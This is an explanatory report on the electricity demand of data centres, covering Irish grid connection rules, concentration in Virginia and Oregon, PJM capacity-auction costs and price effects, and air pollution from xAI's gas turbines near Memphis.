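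Limits on new connections can take years to affect consumption. Data centres' electricity use nearly doubled between 2021 and 2025, probably because companies kept filling existing sites and finishing those that already had a connection agreement. Annual growth slowed from more than 30% in 2021 and 2022 to 10% in 2024 and 2025.

On 12 December 2025 the CRU published a policy that replaces the 2021 direction and applies only to data centres (Arthur Cox, *New connection policy for data centres in Ireland*, 2025). Older applications stay under the older rules. For new ones, the requirements depend on the site's maximum import capacity, which is the most power it may take from the grid. This capacity is measured in megavolt-amperes (MVA), and for a data centre one MVA is close to one megawatt.

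| Maximum import capacity | Generation or storage the developer must provide | Renewable electricity |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 MVA | None | None |
| 1 to under 10 MVA | On-site generation to match the full import capacity | 80% of annual demand |
| 10 MVA or more | Power plants or storage, on site or close by, that match the full import capacity and sell into the wholesale market | 80% of annual demand |

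The CRU counts generation at a "de-rated" value, which allows for times when a plant is unavailable. The renewable electricity must come from additional generation in Ireland, and a data centre has six years after it starts up to reach the full 80%.

Suppose a developer wants a 100 MVA connection for a data centre that will draw 50 MW on average, or 438 GWh a year. The renewable requirement is 350 GWh a year, roughly the output of a 133 MW wind farm running at 30% of capacity. The developer also needs power plants or batteries with a de-rated capacity of 100 MW, so that power is available when supply is tightest. The wind farm counts towards that total only at its de-rated capacity, because it may produce almost nothing on a calm winter evening.

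EirGrid and ESB Networks must still check whether the proposed site is in a constrained part of the grid, and can refuse a connection if it is. The policy lists greater Dublin as under significant pressure and Galway, Limerick, Cork and Waterford as possible problem areas, according to The Irish Times' *New data centres must generate and supply electricity to wider market* (2025). If a data centre later fails to meet its obligations, the grid companies can reduce its import capacity or make its supply interruptible.

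Digital Infrastructure Ireland, an industry group, objected that an on-site power plant can double the cost of building a data centre. It added that such plants are complex to run and that their emissions are harder to reduce. Matheson points out that Ireland pays power plants to be available when needed, usually under ten-year contracts for new capacity, but plants belonging to new data centres can get only one-year contracts.

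The objection about emissions has some merit, since many developers would probably meet the generation rule with gas. In January 2026, the government published a plan to reduce the conflict by encouraging very large users to build next to renewable power, especially from 2030.

The Irish Times reports a forecast that data centres will use 30% of Ireland's electricity by 2032. If electricity use kept growing at its 2025 rates, 10% a year for data centres and 2% for other customers, the data centre share would pass 30% in 2030, so the forecast implies that data centre growth will slow further.

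### Virginia and the American clusters

The part of Virginia that the utility Dominion Energy serves has the world's largest concentration of data centres. EIA's *Commercial electricity sales have soared in Virginia, driven by data centers* (2026) attributes this to the area's fibre-optic connections, available land and power infrastructure. Commercial customers in Virginia bought nearly 30 TWh more electricity in 2025 than in 2019, a larger increase than in any other state except Texas.

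Estimates of the share of Virginia's electricity used by data centres run from 15.5% to 31%. The lowest comes from a Harvard-led study of 403 US hyperscale data centres, as reported in Fortune's *Data centers went from about 3% of Oregon’s electricity use* (2026). The highest comes from Shah's *Data Centers Use 31% of Virginia’s Electricity* (2026), a podcast page that gives no method.

| Estimate for Virginia | Share | What it covers |
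|---|---|---|
| Harvard-led study, in Fortune | 15.5% | 142 hyperscale sites, compared with the state's 2024 electricity sales |
| EPRI | over 25% | All data centres, including cryptocurrency mining |
| Dominion Energy, in Fortune | 28% | Dominion's own sales in Virginia in 2025 |
| Shah | about 31% | The whole state in 2025 |

The Harvard-led study's estimate is low because it includes only hyperscale sites that the researchers could verify. Its national total of 82 TWh is less than half of Berkeley Lab's 192 TWh for 2024. Dominion's data cover only its own customers, and other utilities also supply Virginia. It is safe to say that data centers use more than a quarter of the state's electricity, but a more precise figure would require data from every utility. Blanford and colleagues project that the share will reach 39% to 57% by 2030.

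Analysts at the consultancy ECOnorthwest and the University of Virginia estimated that data centres' share of Oregon's electricity rose from about 3% in 2015 to about 23% in 2025, and that data centres accounted for about 96% of the growth in the state's electricity sales after 2020. In the Harvard-led study, hyperscale sites alone used 18.6% of Oregon's electricity.

Five regional clusters hold nearly half of US data centre capacity, according to the IEA, as quoted by Our World in Data. Half of the US data centres under development are in existing large clusters, according to an IEA analysis covered in ITPro's *AI will chew through the same amount of energy as Japan*. The largest AI sites are also usually near cities. Of 21 under construction in the United States, 19 are within 65 km of a city with at least 100,000 people, according to the IEA.

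### From the world share to a local share

A region's concentration ratio compares its share of the world's data centre electricity with its share of all electricity:

concentration ratio = (regional data centre electricity ÷ world data centre electricity) ÷ (regional electricity ÷ world electricity)

A ratio of 1 means that a region has as much data centre demand as its size would suggest. Multiplying the ratio by the world share, which is world data centre electricity divided by world electricity, cancels both world totals. What remains is regional data centre electricity divided by regional electricity, so

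local share = world share × concentration ratio

Data centres used 7.66 of the 33.0 TWh of electricity consumed in Ireland, or 23%. Worldwide, they used 485 TWh, or 1.53% of the 31,800 TWh generated. Ireland's share is 15.2 times the world share because the country accounted for 1.58% of the world's data centre electricity use, while its total electricity use equalled only 0.104% of world generation.

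For the United States, the IEA's estimate of 224 TWh for data centres and a total demand of about 4,170 TWh give a much lower ratio:

| | Share of data centre electricity | Share of all electricity | Concentration ratio | Local share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland | 1.58% | 0.104% | 15.2 | 23% |
| United States | 46% | 13% | 3.5 | 5.4% |
| World without the United States | 54% | 87% | 0.6 | about 1% |

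The world figure of 31,800 TWh is for electricity generated, while the national figures are for consumption. Using world consumption of 28,600 TWh instead lowers Ireland's ratio to 13.7 and raises the world share to 1.7%, but their product is still 23%.

The formula can also be rearranged to find the ratio from a known local share. Dominion's 28% divided by the global 1.53% gives a ratio of 18 for its Virginia customers, and Oregon's 23% gives 15, about the same as Ireland's. Europe's average share is 1.6%, according to Our World in Data, so its ratio is close to 1. Averages for large regions therefore hide most of the clustering. The US ratio of 3.5, for example, is an average of Virginia and Oregon with states that have few data centres.

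The formula is true by definition, but it can't predict a local share unless the concentration ratio stays the same. In the IEA's Base Case, data centres' share of world electricity consumption rises from 1.7% in 2025 to 2.8% in 2030. At a constant ratio, Ireland's share would rise to more than 38%. The Irish forecast of 30% by 2032 implies that the ratio will fall, as companies build data centres faster in other countries than in Ireland.

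### Why grid strain does not add up

The strain on the grids in Ireland and Virginia can't be added together the way their terawatt-hours can. A grid is under strain when it has trouble delivering enough power at a particular time and place. This depends on peak demand, the available power plants, the lines connecting those plants to customers, and how quickly demand is growing compared with how quickly the utility can build.

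In a hypothetical example with two separate grids, Grid A has a peak demand of 20,000 MW and can supply 24,000 MW, leaving 4,000 MW to spare. Grid B has a peak demand of 5,000 MW and can supply 5,200 MW, leaving 200 MW. A company plans two data centres that each draw a steady 150 MW.

| Where the company builds | Spare power in grid A | Spare power in grid B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both in grid A | 3,700 MW | 200 MW | 3,900 MW |
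| One in each | 3,850 MW | 50 MW | 3,900 MW |
| Both in grid B | 4,000 MW | −100 MW | 3,900 MW |

In every case, the data centres use 2.6 TWh a year and the two grids together have 3,900 MW to spare. But if the company builds both data centres in grid B, that grid is 100 MW short at its peak. A new line from grid A could solve the problem, but it might take many years to build, while a data centre can open within a few years. EPRI identifies this mismatch as a major challenge.

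The company could also reduce its demand when grid B is short of power. If the shortage lasts for 50 hours a year, cutting demand by 100 MW during those hours would prevent the shortage and reduce the data centres' annual electricity use by only 5 GWh, or about 0.2%.

Virginia's government wants to use this kind of flexibility. Its 2026 energy plan (Virginia Energy, 2026) notes that utilities have built grids for a few peak hours and that average use nationally is only about 50%. The plan would require new large data centres to show that they can cut demand in an emergency, for example by using batteries or postponing computing work. This would help with a shortage at peak times, but less with a local line that is full for much of the year.

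Summer peak demand in the Dominion area reached 23,905 MW in 2025, 23% higher than in 2019, according to the EIA. The winter peak rose by about 7,900 MW, or 45%, over six years to reach 25,413 MW in 2025–26.

Data centres probably didn't cause all of this. The 30 TWh of extra commercial sales in Virginia averages only 3,400 MW over a year, and electric vehicles and heating have also added to demand. A winter peak also depends heavily on how cold the coldest days are. But a utility has to meet the whole peak, whatever causes it.

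Planners also have to guess how fast the peak will grow. PJM, which operates the grid in 13 states and Washington, DC, expects summer peaks in the Dominion area to rise by 5.4% a year over the next decade, down from the 6.3% it forecast a year earlier. Starting from the 2025 peak, the two rates lead to peaks about 3,600 MW apart after ten years, a gap equal to the output of several large power stations. The utility risks shortages if it builds too little, and someone has to pay for the unused equipment if it builds too much.

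### A forecast of regional stress

Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress*, tried to forecast which regions will have the most difficulty. They projected the electricity use of six companies (Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Oracle and Apple) to 2030 and compared it with each region's expected supply. The method has four main steps:

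1. The researchers collected company reports, policy documents and news articles from 2015 to 2025. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, a small language model, used them to predict where each company would build. A region scored higher if the documents about it were relevant and positive in tone.
2. The same model estimated the number of chips at each site, their power and utilisation, and the site's PUE.
3. The researchers assumed that electricity use at existing sites would grow by 10% a year. For AI work at new sites, they assumed 15%, 25% or 35% a year in three scenarios.
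4. They divided the total among regions. AI demand at new sites followed the language model's predictions, and all other demand followed the number of campuses each company already had in a region.

They then calculated a Power Stress Index:

Power Stress Index = data centre electricity ÷ electricity generated in the region

The researchers assume that generation in each region will keep growing at its 2019 to 2024 rate. They treat an index above 0.25 as moderate stress and one above 0.40 as high stress.

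The six companies' electricity use rises from about 118 TWh in 2024 to between 239 and 295 TWh in 2030, with nearly two-thirds of it in fewer than ten regions. Ireland's index approaches 0.5 and Oregon's is above 0.25. Virginia, Nebraska and Washington state are between 0.20 and 0.30, while Texas, Japan and Australia are below 0.10.

The language model affects these results less than the description suggests. At 10% growth a year, the original 118 TWh reaches 209 TWh by 2030, which is 71% to 87% of the projected total. The researchers distribute all 209 TWh by the location of existing campuses, counting small and large campuses equally. The regional pattern therefore mainly reflects where the companies already are.

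In the first step, the researchers calculate each region's probability by multiplying its tone score by its relevance score and dividing by the sum of these products for all regions. Tone scores run from −1 to +1, so unless the researchers rescaled them, a region with bad press gets a negative probability, which is impossible.

Chen and colleagues checked their total against the IEA's projection of 945 TWh for data centres in 2030. They assumed that hyperscale sites use 70% of data centre electricity and that the six companies account for 40% of the hyperscale part, which gives 265 TWh. Elsewhere in the paper, they nearly reverse these shares, putting hyperscale operators at 41% of capacity and the six companies at 70% to 75% of the hyperscale part. Those figures give 271 to 291 TWh, so the check still supports their total despite the inconsistency. It does not test the forecasts for individual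 regions.

Irish and American data provide a rough test of the study's forecasts. The study's forecast for the six companies' use in Ireland is above 15 TWh in 2030. All Irish data centres used 7.7 TWh in 2025, so reaching 15 TWh would take growth of more than 14% a year, up from 10% recently, despite stricter connection rules. The forecast for Ireland therefore looks too high. The forecast for Virginia is probably too low, since data centres there already use more than a quarter of the state's electricity. Part of the difference is that the index covers only six companies.

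The index is also a local share, since it compares a year's consumption with a year's generation. It leaves out peak demand, full transmission lines and imports from neighbouring regions. A low value for Texas, for example, doesn't rule out a shortage around one fast-growing cluster there. The study is useful for identifying places to examine more closely, but finding out whether a grid can meet demand requires a model of that grid.

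### Two mistaken inferences

Ireland's data centres use 23% of the country's electricity but only about 0.02% of the world's. People sometimes conclude from the Irish figure that data centres must use a large part of the world's electricity. But if a place has a concentration ratio of 15, treating its local share as the world share overstates the world share by a factor of 15.

Data centres use 1.5% of the world's electricity, but that share is compatible with almost no demand in one region and 28% in another. The low world figure therefore doesn't show that complaints from Dublin or northern Virginia are exaggerated. EirGrid has to supply only its own region, and it can have reason to restrict connections even if the world could easily generate another 1.5%, because spare power stations in other parts of the world cannot supply Dublin.

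A high local share doesn't prove that a grid is strained. A region with plenty of generation, strong lines and time to prepare could serve a 25% share, while a sudden increase from 1% to 5% could overwhelm a weaker grid.

### How much of this is AI

Neither the Irish nor the Virginia figure separates AI from other computing. EPRI estimates that AI accounts for 15% to 25% of the electricity that US data centres use. If AI's share were the same in Irish data centres, it would use about 3.5% to 6% of the country's electricity, but no public measurement confirms this.

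Data centres' electricity use in Ireland also began growing well before generative AI became popular. They already used 18% of Irish electricity when OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. About 63% of the increase between 2015 and 2025 had happened by the end of 2022, and growth was fastest in 2021 and 2022. Some of that electricity powered older kinds of AI, such as recommendation systems, but chatbots and image generators cannot explain the growth before 2023. They may account for much of the growth since then, though some of the largest AI projects probably went to other countries because of the restrictions on new connections.

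## Data centres and electricity prices in the mid-Atlantic United States

Rapid growth in demand can raise electricity prices as well as strain a grid. PJM, whose territory includes Virginia, serves more than 67 million people in the mid-Atlantic and Midwest (PJM, 2025). Wholesale power there, which suppliers buy and resell to customers, cost 76% more in the first three months of 2026 than a year earlier. Bloomberg Government's *AI Buildout Drives 76% Power Bill Jump on Largest US Grid* (2026) attributed the jump to "rampant demand from data centers", and E&E News ran a similar headline, *Data centers drive 76% surge in PJM power prices* (2026). But a 2025 Berkeley Lab study found that growth in US states' electricity use was associated with lower average retail prices.

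### Paying for capacity in advance

A power station earns money by selling energy, measured in megawatt-hours. In PJM it can also sell capacity, a promise to be available in a future year. PJM buys capacity at auctions, each for a delivery year from June to May. Recent auctions took place roughly one to two years ahead.

PJM forecasts the highest demand in the delivery year and adds a reserve for breakdowns and extreme weather. It then tries to buy that amount at the lowest cost, according to PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026). Every power station that sells capacity in an area gets the same price, which depends on the most expensive offer PJM needs to accept.

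The forecast includes data centres that do not exist yet, so it can raise the price before they use any electricity. Suppose PJM needs 100,000 MW of capacity and can buy it for $100 per megawatt per day. If utilities then forecast 5,000 MW of new data centres, PJM has to accept offers of up to $250.

| | Without new data centres | With new data centres |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity bought | 100,000 MW | 105,000 MW |
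| Price per MW per day | $100 | $250 |
| Cost for the year | $3.65 billion | $9.58 billion |

The data centres add 5% to the capacity bought but 163% to the cost, and most of the extra money goes to power stations that already existed. If the data centres open on time and pay the same price as everyone else, they pay about $0.46 billion and the other customers pay $9.13 billion, up from $3.65 billion. If the data centres never open, the other customers pay the whole $9.58 billion.

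High prices should attract new power stations, which would eventually bring prices down, but so far this has not happened fast enough. *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (State of New Jersey, 2026) found that investors hesitate because they don't know how fast data centres will grow or how PJM will change its market. In July 2026 the auction price reached its legal limit again and the shortage of capacity grew (Howland, *PJM capacity prices hit price cap, reserve shortfall grows*, 2026).

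### The cost of the auctions without data centres

Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent market monitor, has estimated what the auctions would have cost if the demand forecast had included no data centre load. It attributes the difference between that estimate and the actual cost to data centres. The results below for the first three auctions come from its *2025 State of the Market Report for PJM* (2026), and those for the fourth come from the July edition of its *Market Monitor Report* (2026).

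| Delivery year | Data centres in the forecast | Price per MW per day | Total cost | Due to data centres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025/26 | 7,927 MW | $269.92 | $14.7 billion | $9.3 billion (64%) |
| 2026/27 | 11,993 MW | $329.17 | $16.1 billion | $7.3 billion (45%) |
| 2027/28 | 17,071 MW | $333.44 | $16.4 billion | $6.5 billion (40%) |
| 2028/29 | 21,470 MW | $325.00 | $16.4 billion | $6.3 billion (38%) |

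The price for 2024/25 had been only $28.92. Over the four later auctions, data centres account for $29.4 billion, or 46% of the cost.

Data centres' share of the cost falls even though the forecast contains more of them each year, because PJM agreed to a price cap after Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, complained about the cost. Without the cap, the 2027/28 auction would have cost $26.3 billion. Assuming the cost without data centres stayed the same, they would have added about $16 billion instead of $6.5 billion. The cap saved customers money but did not add any generating capacity. PJM bought 6,517 MW less than it needed for that year, which left a reserve margin of 14.4% instead of the 20% target.

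Nearly all of the cost comes from data centres that were not yet running. Utility Dive reports that unbuilt data centres account for about $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion for 2027/28. Over the first three auctions, forecast growth accounts for $21.3 billion of the $23.1 billion that the monitor attributes to data centres.

The Maryland Office of People's Counsel (2025), which represents the state's utility customers, complained that utilities used widely varying standards to decide which proposed data centres to include in their forecasts. PJM's forecast of January 2026 lowered expected peaks through 2032, partly because of better vetting, according to the American Public Power Association (2026). Utilities later cut their forecasts again. PJM had planned to buy an extra 6,800 MW for large new customers, but Howland (2026) reported that analysts at the investment bank Jefferies said it might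 need as little as 630 MW. These revisions suggest that customers may already have paid for some data centres that will open late or not at all.

The monitor's calculation is good evidence that data centre forecasts raised the cost of these auctions, but it changes only demand. If prices had stayed low, owners might have closed more power stations, which would have made the saving smaller. Removing 5,000 MW of factories instead of the data centres would also have lowered the price just as much. It makes sense to single out data centres because they account for most of the growth in demand, though PJM's own report on the 2027/28 shortfall also attributes it to supply-chain problems.

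### How much of the 76% increase came from data centres

Capacity is only one part of the cost of wholesale power. The April edition of Monitoring Analytics' *Market Monitor Report* (2026) breaks down the increase, in dollars per megawatt-hour:

| Component | Early 2025 | Early 2026 | Share of the increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 54.67 | 97.56 | 73% |
| Capacity | 3.57 | 17.78 | 24% |
| Transmission | 17.86 | 18.80 | 2% |
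| Other | 1.68 | 2.39 | 1% |
| Total | 77.78 | 136.53 | |

Ostrovsky, citing the monitor, writes that data centres contributed up to a quarter of the increase. The monitor's press release on those three months, Monitoring Analytics' *MARKET MONITOR FINDS PJM WHOLESALE ELECTRICITY MARKETS COMPETITIVE* (2026), does not include this share. Ostrovsky's figure is probably the 24% for capacity. That would overstate data centres' effect on capacity costs, because the monitor says they did not cause all of the rise in those costs.

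The auction results give a closer estimate. Data centres added $9.33 billion for the year that ended in May 2026, or about $2.33 billion for three months. Customers used 213 TWh in those months, so the effect was $10.94 per megawatt-hour, or 19% of the $58.75 increase. The same method gives $10.48 for January to July 2026, which matches the monitor's figure in the August *Market Monitor Report*.

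Energy made up most of the increase. The winter was cold, and Storm Fern hit the region in late January. Fuel accounted for 42% of the rise in PJM's energy price. Another 28% came from penalties, normally $2,000 per megawatt-hour, that can set the price when a power line is over its limit and no power station can relieve it. The monitor argues that PJM triggers these penalties too often by lowering the line limits in its software.

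The share of the cost increase due to data centres varies greatly by month. In January, the total cost rose by almost $100 per megawatt-hour, and data centres added about $10 of that, or about a tenth, through their effect on capacity costs. In March, energy cost about the same as a year earlier and the total rose by $19, of which data centres added about $12, or nearly two-thirds.

Utility Dive (2026) points out that none of these shares includes data centres' effect on energy and transmission prices. Data centres probably had some effect on these prices. For example, on 26 May 2026, lines in northern Virginia's "Data Center Alley" exceeded their limits for several hours. The true share for the first quarter could therefore be higher than 19%, but the evidence does not support attributing the whole 76% to data centres. New England's wholesale costs rose by 48% in 2025, about as much as PJM's.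 ISO New England's *ISO-NE market monitor issues 2025 report* (2026) attributes this to more expensive gas, tighter supply, and changes in power stations and market rules.

From January to July 2026, PJM's wholesale power cost $116.53 per megawatt-hour. It would have cost $106.05 without data centres' effect on capacity, so data centres account for 9% of the price. The 19% above is a share of the first-quarter increase, so the two figures are compatible.

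The difference of $10.48 is about one cent per kilowatt-hour. An average American household uses about 29 kilowatt-hours a day, so it would pay roughly $110 more a year if suppliers passed the cost on evenly. Actual bills will vary, partly because some utilities supply their own capacity instead of buying it at auction.

### How growing demand can lower prices

New data centres can lower prices by sharing the fixed costs of power stations and lines, which a utility pays however much electricity it sells.

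Suppose a utility has fixed costs of $1 billion a year, sells 10 TWh and spends $40 on fuel for each megawatt-hour. It has to charge $140 per megawatt-hour to cover its costs. A group of data centres then plans to use 2 TWh a year.

| Situation | Fixed costs | Sales | Price per MWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the data centres | $1.0 billion | 10 TWh | $140 |
| They use spare capacity | $1.0 billion | 12 TWh | $123 |
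| They need $0.4 billion a year of new plant and lines | $1.4 billion | 12 TWh | $157 |
| The utility builds for them, but they never open | $1.4 billion | 10 TWh | $180 |

With fuel costs unchanged, the price falls if

new fixed costs ÷ new sales < existing fixed costs ÷ existing sales

Existing fixed costs here are $100 per megawatt-hour, so the data centres lower the price if the new plant and lines cost less than $200 million a year. The IEA adds that steady demand helps because it leaves expensive power stations and lines idle less often.

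The Berkeley Lab finding applies to a period when many utilities had spare capacity. US electricity demand grew by only 0.1% a year between 2005 and 2019, then by 1.7% a year between 2020 and 2025, according to Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid. Ostrovsky reports that the states where data centres use the largest share of electricity, such as Virginia, Oregon and Iowa, often had smaller price increases than the national average between 2020 and 2025.

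This correlation does not prove that data centres kept prices down. Developers look for cheap electricity, and prices in the states they choose might have risen slowly anyway.

An average retail price can also fall without helping households. If homes use 10 TWh at 16 cents per kilowatt-hour, and new data centres use 5 TWh at 8 cents, the average price falls from 16 cents to 13.3 cents, but households still pay 16 cents. To find out whether households benefited, researchers would need to compare residential prices and account for other differences between the states.

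### The comparison with Texas

Texas has also gained many data centres, but its electricity prices rose much less than PJM's in early 2026, roughly in line with the national average. According to Ostrovsky, some industry observers conclude that PJM's forecasts, rather than data centres' actual electricity use, caused the larger increase there.

A plausible explanation is that Texas has no capacity auction, so power stations earn most of their money by selling energy. A forecast of new data centres therefore does not immediately add a capacity charge to everyone's costs, though prices can rise sharply later if the data centres open and supply is short.

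But the forecasts cannot explain the whole difference. Even if PJM's capacity costs had not changed, its wholesale power would have cost 57% more than a year earlier. Unless prices in Texas rose by a similar amount, weather, fuel or transmission must explain part of the difference. The comparison still shows that a region can add many data centres without a price increase as large as PJM's.

### Whether the findings conflict

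The three findings seem to disagree about whether data centres raise prices, but they measure different things.

| Evidence | Period | What it compares | What it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring Analytics | Auctions for June 2025 to May 2029 | PJM's wholesale capacity costs with and without data centres | Data centre forecasts raised these costs |
| Berkeley Lab | Mostly before mid-2025 | Growth in electricity use and average retail prices across states | Growth does not always raise prices |
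| Texas comparison | Early 2026 | Price increases in two regions | Market rules and local conditions may matter |

Retail electricity prices in Virginia rose relatively slowly between 2020 and 2025. Most of that period came before capacity costs jumped in PJM, the regional grid that includes Virginia. Capacity in PJM cost about $4 per megawatt-hour of electricity used in May 2025 and $18 in June, when the new auction price took effect. Data centres could have helped spread Virginia's fixed costs in the early 2020s and then raised its capacity costs once supply became tight.

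The PJM result covers one region with a shortage of capacity and an auction that charges for forecast demand, so it does not show that AI raises everyone's electricity bills. It also covers all data centres, not only those that run AI, although AI probably accounts for a larger share of the planned growth than of current use.

A national average can hide a large price increase in PJM. PJM's customers used about 811 TWh in 2025, or 19% of US electricity, so an extra $10.48 per megawatt-hour there raises the national average by only $2, or 0.2 cents per kilowatt-hour. Slightly lower prices elsewhere could cancel that out, but PJM's customers would still pay billions of dollars more.

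### Who pays under different rules

Regulators can change how much of the cost falls on other customers. In the example where the data centres need new plant and lines, they cost the utility $480 million a year ($400 million in fixed costs and $80 million in fuel). At the common price of $157 per megawatt-hour, they pay $313 million and everyone else pays the remaining $167 million. If the utility instead charged the data centres the full $480 million, the price for other customers would stay at $140.

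A contract also has to cover data centres that open late or use less electricity than planned. It could require them to pay the $400 million however much they use. In October 2025, PJM's staff suggested that large customers post financial security for the capacity they plan to buy, according to Utility Dive. This would help protect other customers if a developer went bankrupt or abandoned a project.

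The monitor wants to go further and hold a separate auction for new data centres. Monitoring Analytics (2026) proposes that each sign a 15-year contract with the owner of a new power station. The two companies would bear all the costs and risks. The ordinary auction would cover other customers and data centres already running on 1 June 2026. Under the monitor's alternative, data centres without their own new supply could connect only if PJM could cut their power first in a shortage.

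This would stop forecasts of new data centres from raising the price everyone pays for capacity. But 15 years is a long commitment for an AI company that may not know how much computing it will need in five. The rule would also treat a new data centre differently from a new factory that uses as much power. And it might not protect other customers completely, because data centres would still compete with them for gas turbines, fuel and construction workers.

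The monitor objects to alternatives that would make PJM or the utilities parties to the contracts, because their other customers would have to pay if a data centre or power station failed. The federal government, the governors of PJM's states and several large technology companies have endorsed the principle that data centres should pay their own costs, but they have not settled how to apply it.

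In November 2026, the monitor and state consumer advocates asked PJM to postpone its December auction until it had removed data centres from the forecast. They warned that going ahead could cost consumers billions of dollars unnecessarily (Howland, 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction until data centers cut*). Removing data centres from the forecast would lower the cost to other customers, but any that opened would still need electricity. PJM would have to find separate supply for them, delay their connections or be ready to cut their power.

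## Gas turbines at xAI's Memphis data centre, and estimates of national health costs

On-site gas turbines release exhaust like a power station's close to a data centre's neighbours. The best-studied example is in and around Memphis, Tennessee, where Elon Musk's AI company xAI, now part of SpaceX, has built two large data centres, Colossus 1 and Colossus 2.

Gas turbines emit nitrogen oxides. One of these gases, nitrogen dioxide, irritates the lungs and can aggravate asthma. Nitrogen oxides also react in the air to form ozone and fine particles (PM2.5). Long-term exposure to these particles raises the risk of dying from heart and lung disease.

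### Two data centres and their turbines

xAI opened Colossus 1 in a former factory in southwest Memphis in 2024. That August the local utility could supply 50 MW, a third of what the company wanted, according to Chow (2025), in *We Are the Last of the Forgotten*, an investigation for TIME. xAI brought in 35 gas turbines with a combined capacity of 421 MW. The manufacturers' data implied that they could emit 1,200 to 2,000 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, more than Memphis airport. The city's mayor said that only 15 were in use, but campaigners' thermal images showed heat coming from 33.

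None of the turbines had an air permit. According to Fortune (2025), county officials said temporary turbines were exempt from needing one for up to 364 days. The Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC), a non-profit law firm, replied that no such exemption exists for turbines.

On 2 July 2025 the county issued a permit for 15 turbines with selective catalytic reduction (SCR), according to the Tri-State Defender, a Memphis newspaper. SCR removes most of the nitrogen oxides from exhaust by reacting them with ammonia over a catalyst. Two weeks later the NAACP (2025), a civil rights organisation, appealed against the permit, which expires on 2 January 2027. Colossus 1 now runs on about a dozen turbines and roughly 300 MW from the grid, according to the radio station WPLN.

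The turbines for Colossus 2 stand just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. The first arrived in August 2025, and by July 2026 there were 59, according to The Next Web's *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted*. *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center* (Qiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that their capacity had reached about 1.8 GW. Mississippi regulators classed them as mobile sources, which exempted them from the permits and emission limits that apply to power stations.

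Only 14 of the Southaven turbines have selective catalytic reduction (SCR). Under an agreement that the state amended in September 2026, xAI cannot add more turbines and must remove most of those without SCR between March and July 2027. Permission for the turbines with SCR expires at the end of 2026, so the cleanest turbines are due to be removed first. xAI is building a permanent gas plant of about 1.24 GW at the site, whose permit requires SCR.

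The NAACP sued xAI in April 2026. It alleges that the company built and ran 27 turbines in Southaven without permits required by the federal Clean Air Act (Jones, 2026, *xAI Citizen Suit Tests Clean Air Act Claims*). The US Justice Department tried to end the case. On 19 October, Judge Debra Brown ruled that the department could take part in the suit but could not dismiss it, according to The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026).

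On 30 October Brown also refused xAI's request to dismiss the case. She wrote that the turbines "are not 'mobile sources'" under Mississippi's clean air plan (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit*, 2026). This contradicts the state's reason for exempting them, but it is not a ruling that xAI broke the law. The suit was still going ahead in early November, according to Ireland's *Mississippi Court Rejects SpaceX’s Bid to Toss Out Southaven Turbines Lawsuit* (2026).

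### What each kind of measurement can show

Southwest Memphis had polluted air long before xAI arrived. Colossus 1 is near a power station, a steelworks and a refinery, and fine particle levels there were already at or near the legal limit. A high reading near the data centre therefore does not show that the turbines caused it. The closest neighbourhoods also had no permanent air monitor, so researchers had to combine other kinds of evidence.

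| Measurement | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite column | Changes over a wide area, including the years before the turbines arrived | How much of the gas is at ground level, and anything at night or under thick cloud |
| Ground sample over a day or two | What people could have breathed at one spot on those days | Days with a different wind or more turbines running |
| Ground monitor over months or years | How often pollution exceeds health limits | Where the pollution came from, unless wind data or other monitors help separate the sources |

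A satellite column is the amount of a gas above a patch of ground, from the surface up through the lower atmosphere. An instrument on the satellite measures it from the sunlight the gas has absorbed. If the column doubles, people on the ground do not necessarily breathe in twice as much of the gas.

### The evidence around Colossus 1

A contractor for the City of Memphis sampled the air at ground level in Boxtown, Whitehaven and downtown on 13 and 16 June 2025. The city reported "no dangerous levels" of pollutants but described the results as "only a snapshot in time", according to MLK50 (2025), a local news site. Each sample took roughly 12 hours. At City Hall, the contractor tied the equipment to a pole under an overhang, and the wind shifted from south-southwest to west during the day, according to the City of Memphis' *Area Air Monitoring Results* (2025).

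The Memphis Flyer reported that SELC objected that the city had not measured ozone. This omission was a serious gap in a test of whether the air was safe, because ozone exceeded federal standards at four of the area's five government monitors from 2022 to 2024. But ozone forms gradually as pollution drifts downwind, so measuring it for two days would have revealed little about the turbines.

In *Air quality analysis reveals minimal changes after xAI data center opens*, Batbaatar and colleagues at the University of Memphis put the emissions xAI had reported into a computer model of how pollution spreads. The model predicted that fine particles would rise by about 1% in two neighbourhoods, and that nitrogen dioxide would stay well below national standards. Satellite measurements of fine particles showed no significant change after 1 September 2024.

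The model's result depends on the company's figures, as The Daily Memphian reported in *Professor says xAI turbines don't affect air quality if company's claims are true*. The newspaper's *Permits not required for temporary xAI turbines* (2024) reports that the turbines were already burning gas by early August 2024, so the "before" period in the satellite comparison includes some of their pollution. Batbaatar and colleagues also cite a two-day ground test from June 2025 in support, but this was probably the city's own test, in which case it should not be counted twice.

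TIME asked researchers at the University of Tennessee to examine nitrogen dioxide, using satellite data from before and after June 2024. Average levels in South Memphis had risen by 3%. Peak levels had risen by 79% immediately around the data centre and by 9% in Boxtown.

Peak pollution can rise a lot while the average rises only a little. Suppose a sensor reads 10 every day for 20 days. If the exhaust drifts over it once and raises that day's reading to 18, the peak rises by 80% and the average by only 4%. But unusual weather or a fire can also cause a peak that lasts only a few days. The Tennessee researchers attributed the changes to both xAI and the nearby Allen gas power station, which had been running more. Their analysis suggests that the turbines added nitrogen dioxide, but it doesn't show how much.

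The two universities' findings conflict less than they seem to. Gas turbines emit a lot of nitrogen oxides but relatively few particles. Most of the particles they cause form hours later, after the wind has carried those oxides away. One would therefore expect nitrogen dioxide to rise beside the site, with little change in fine particles.

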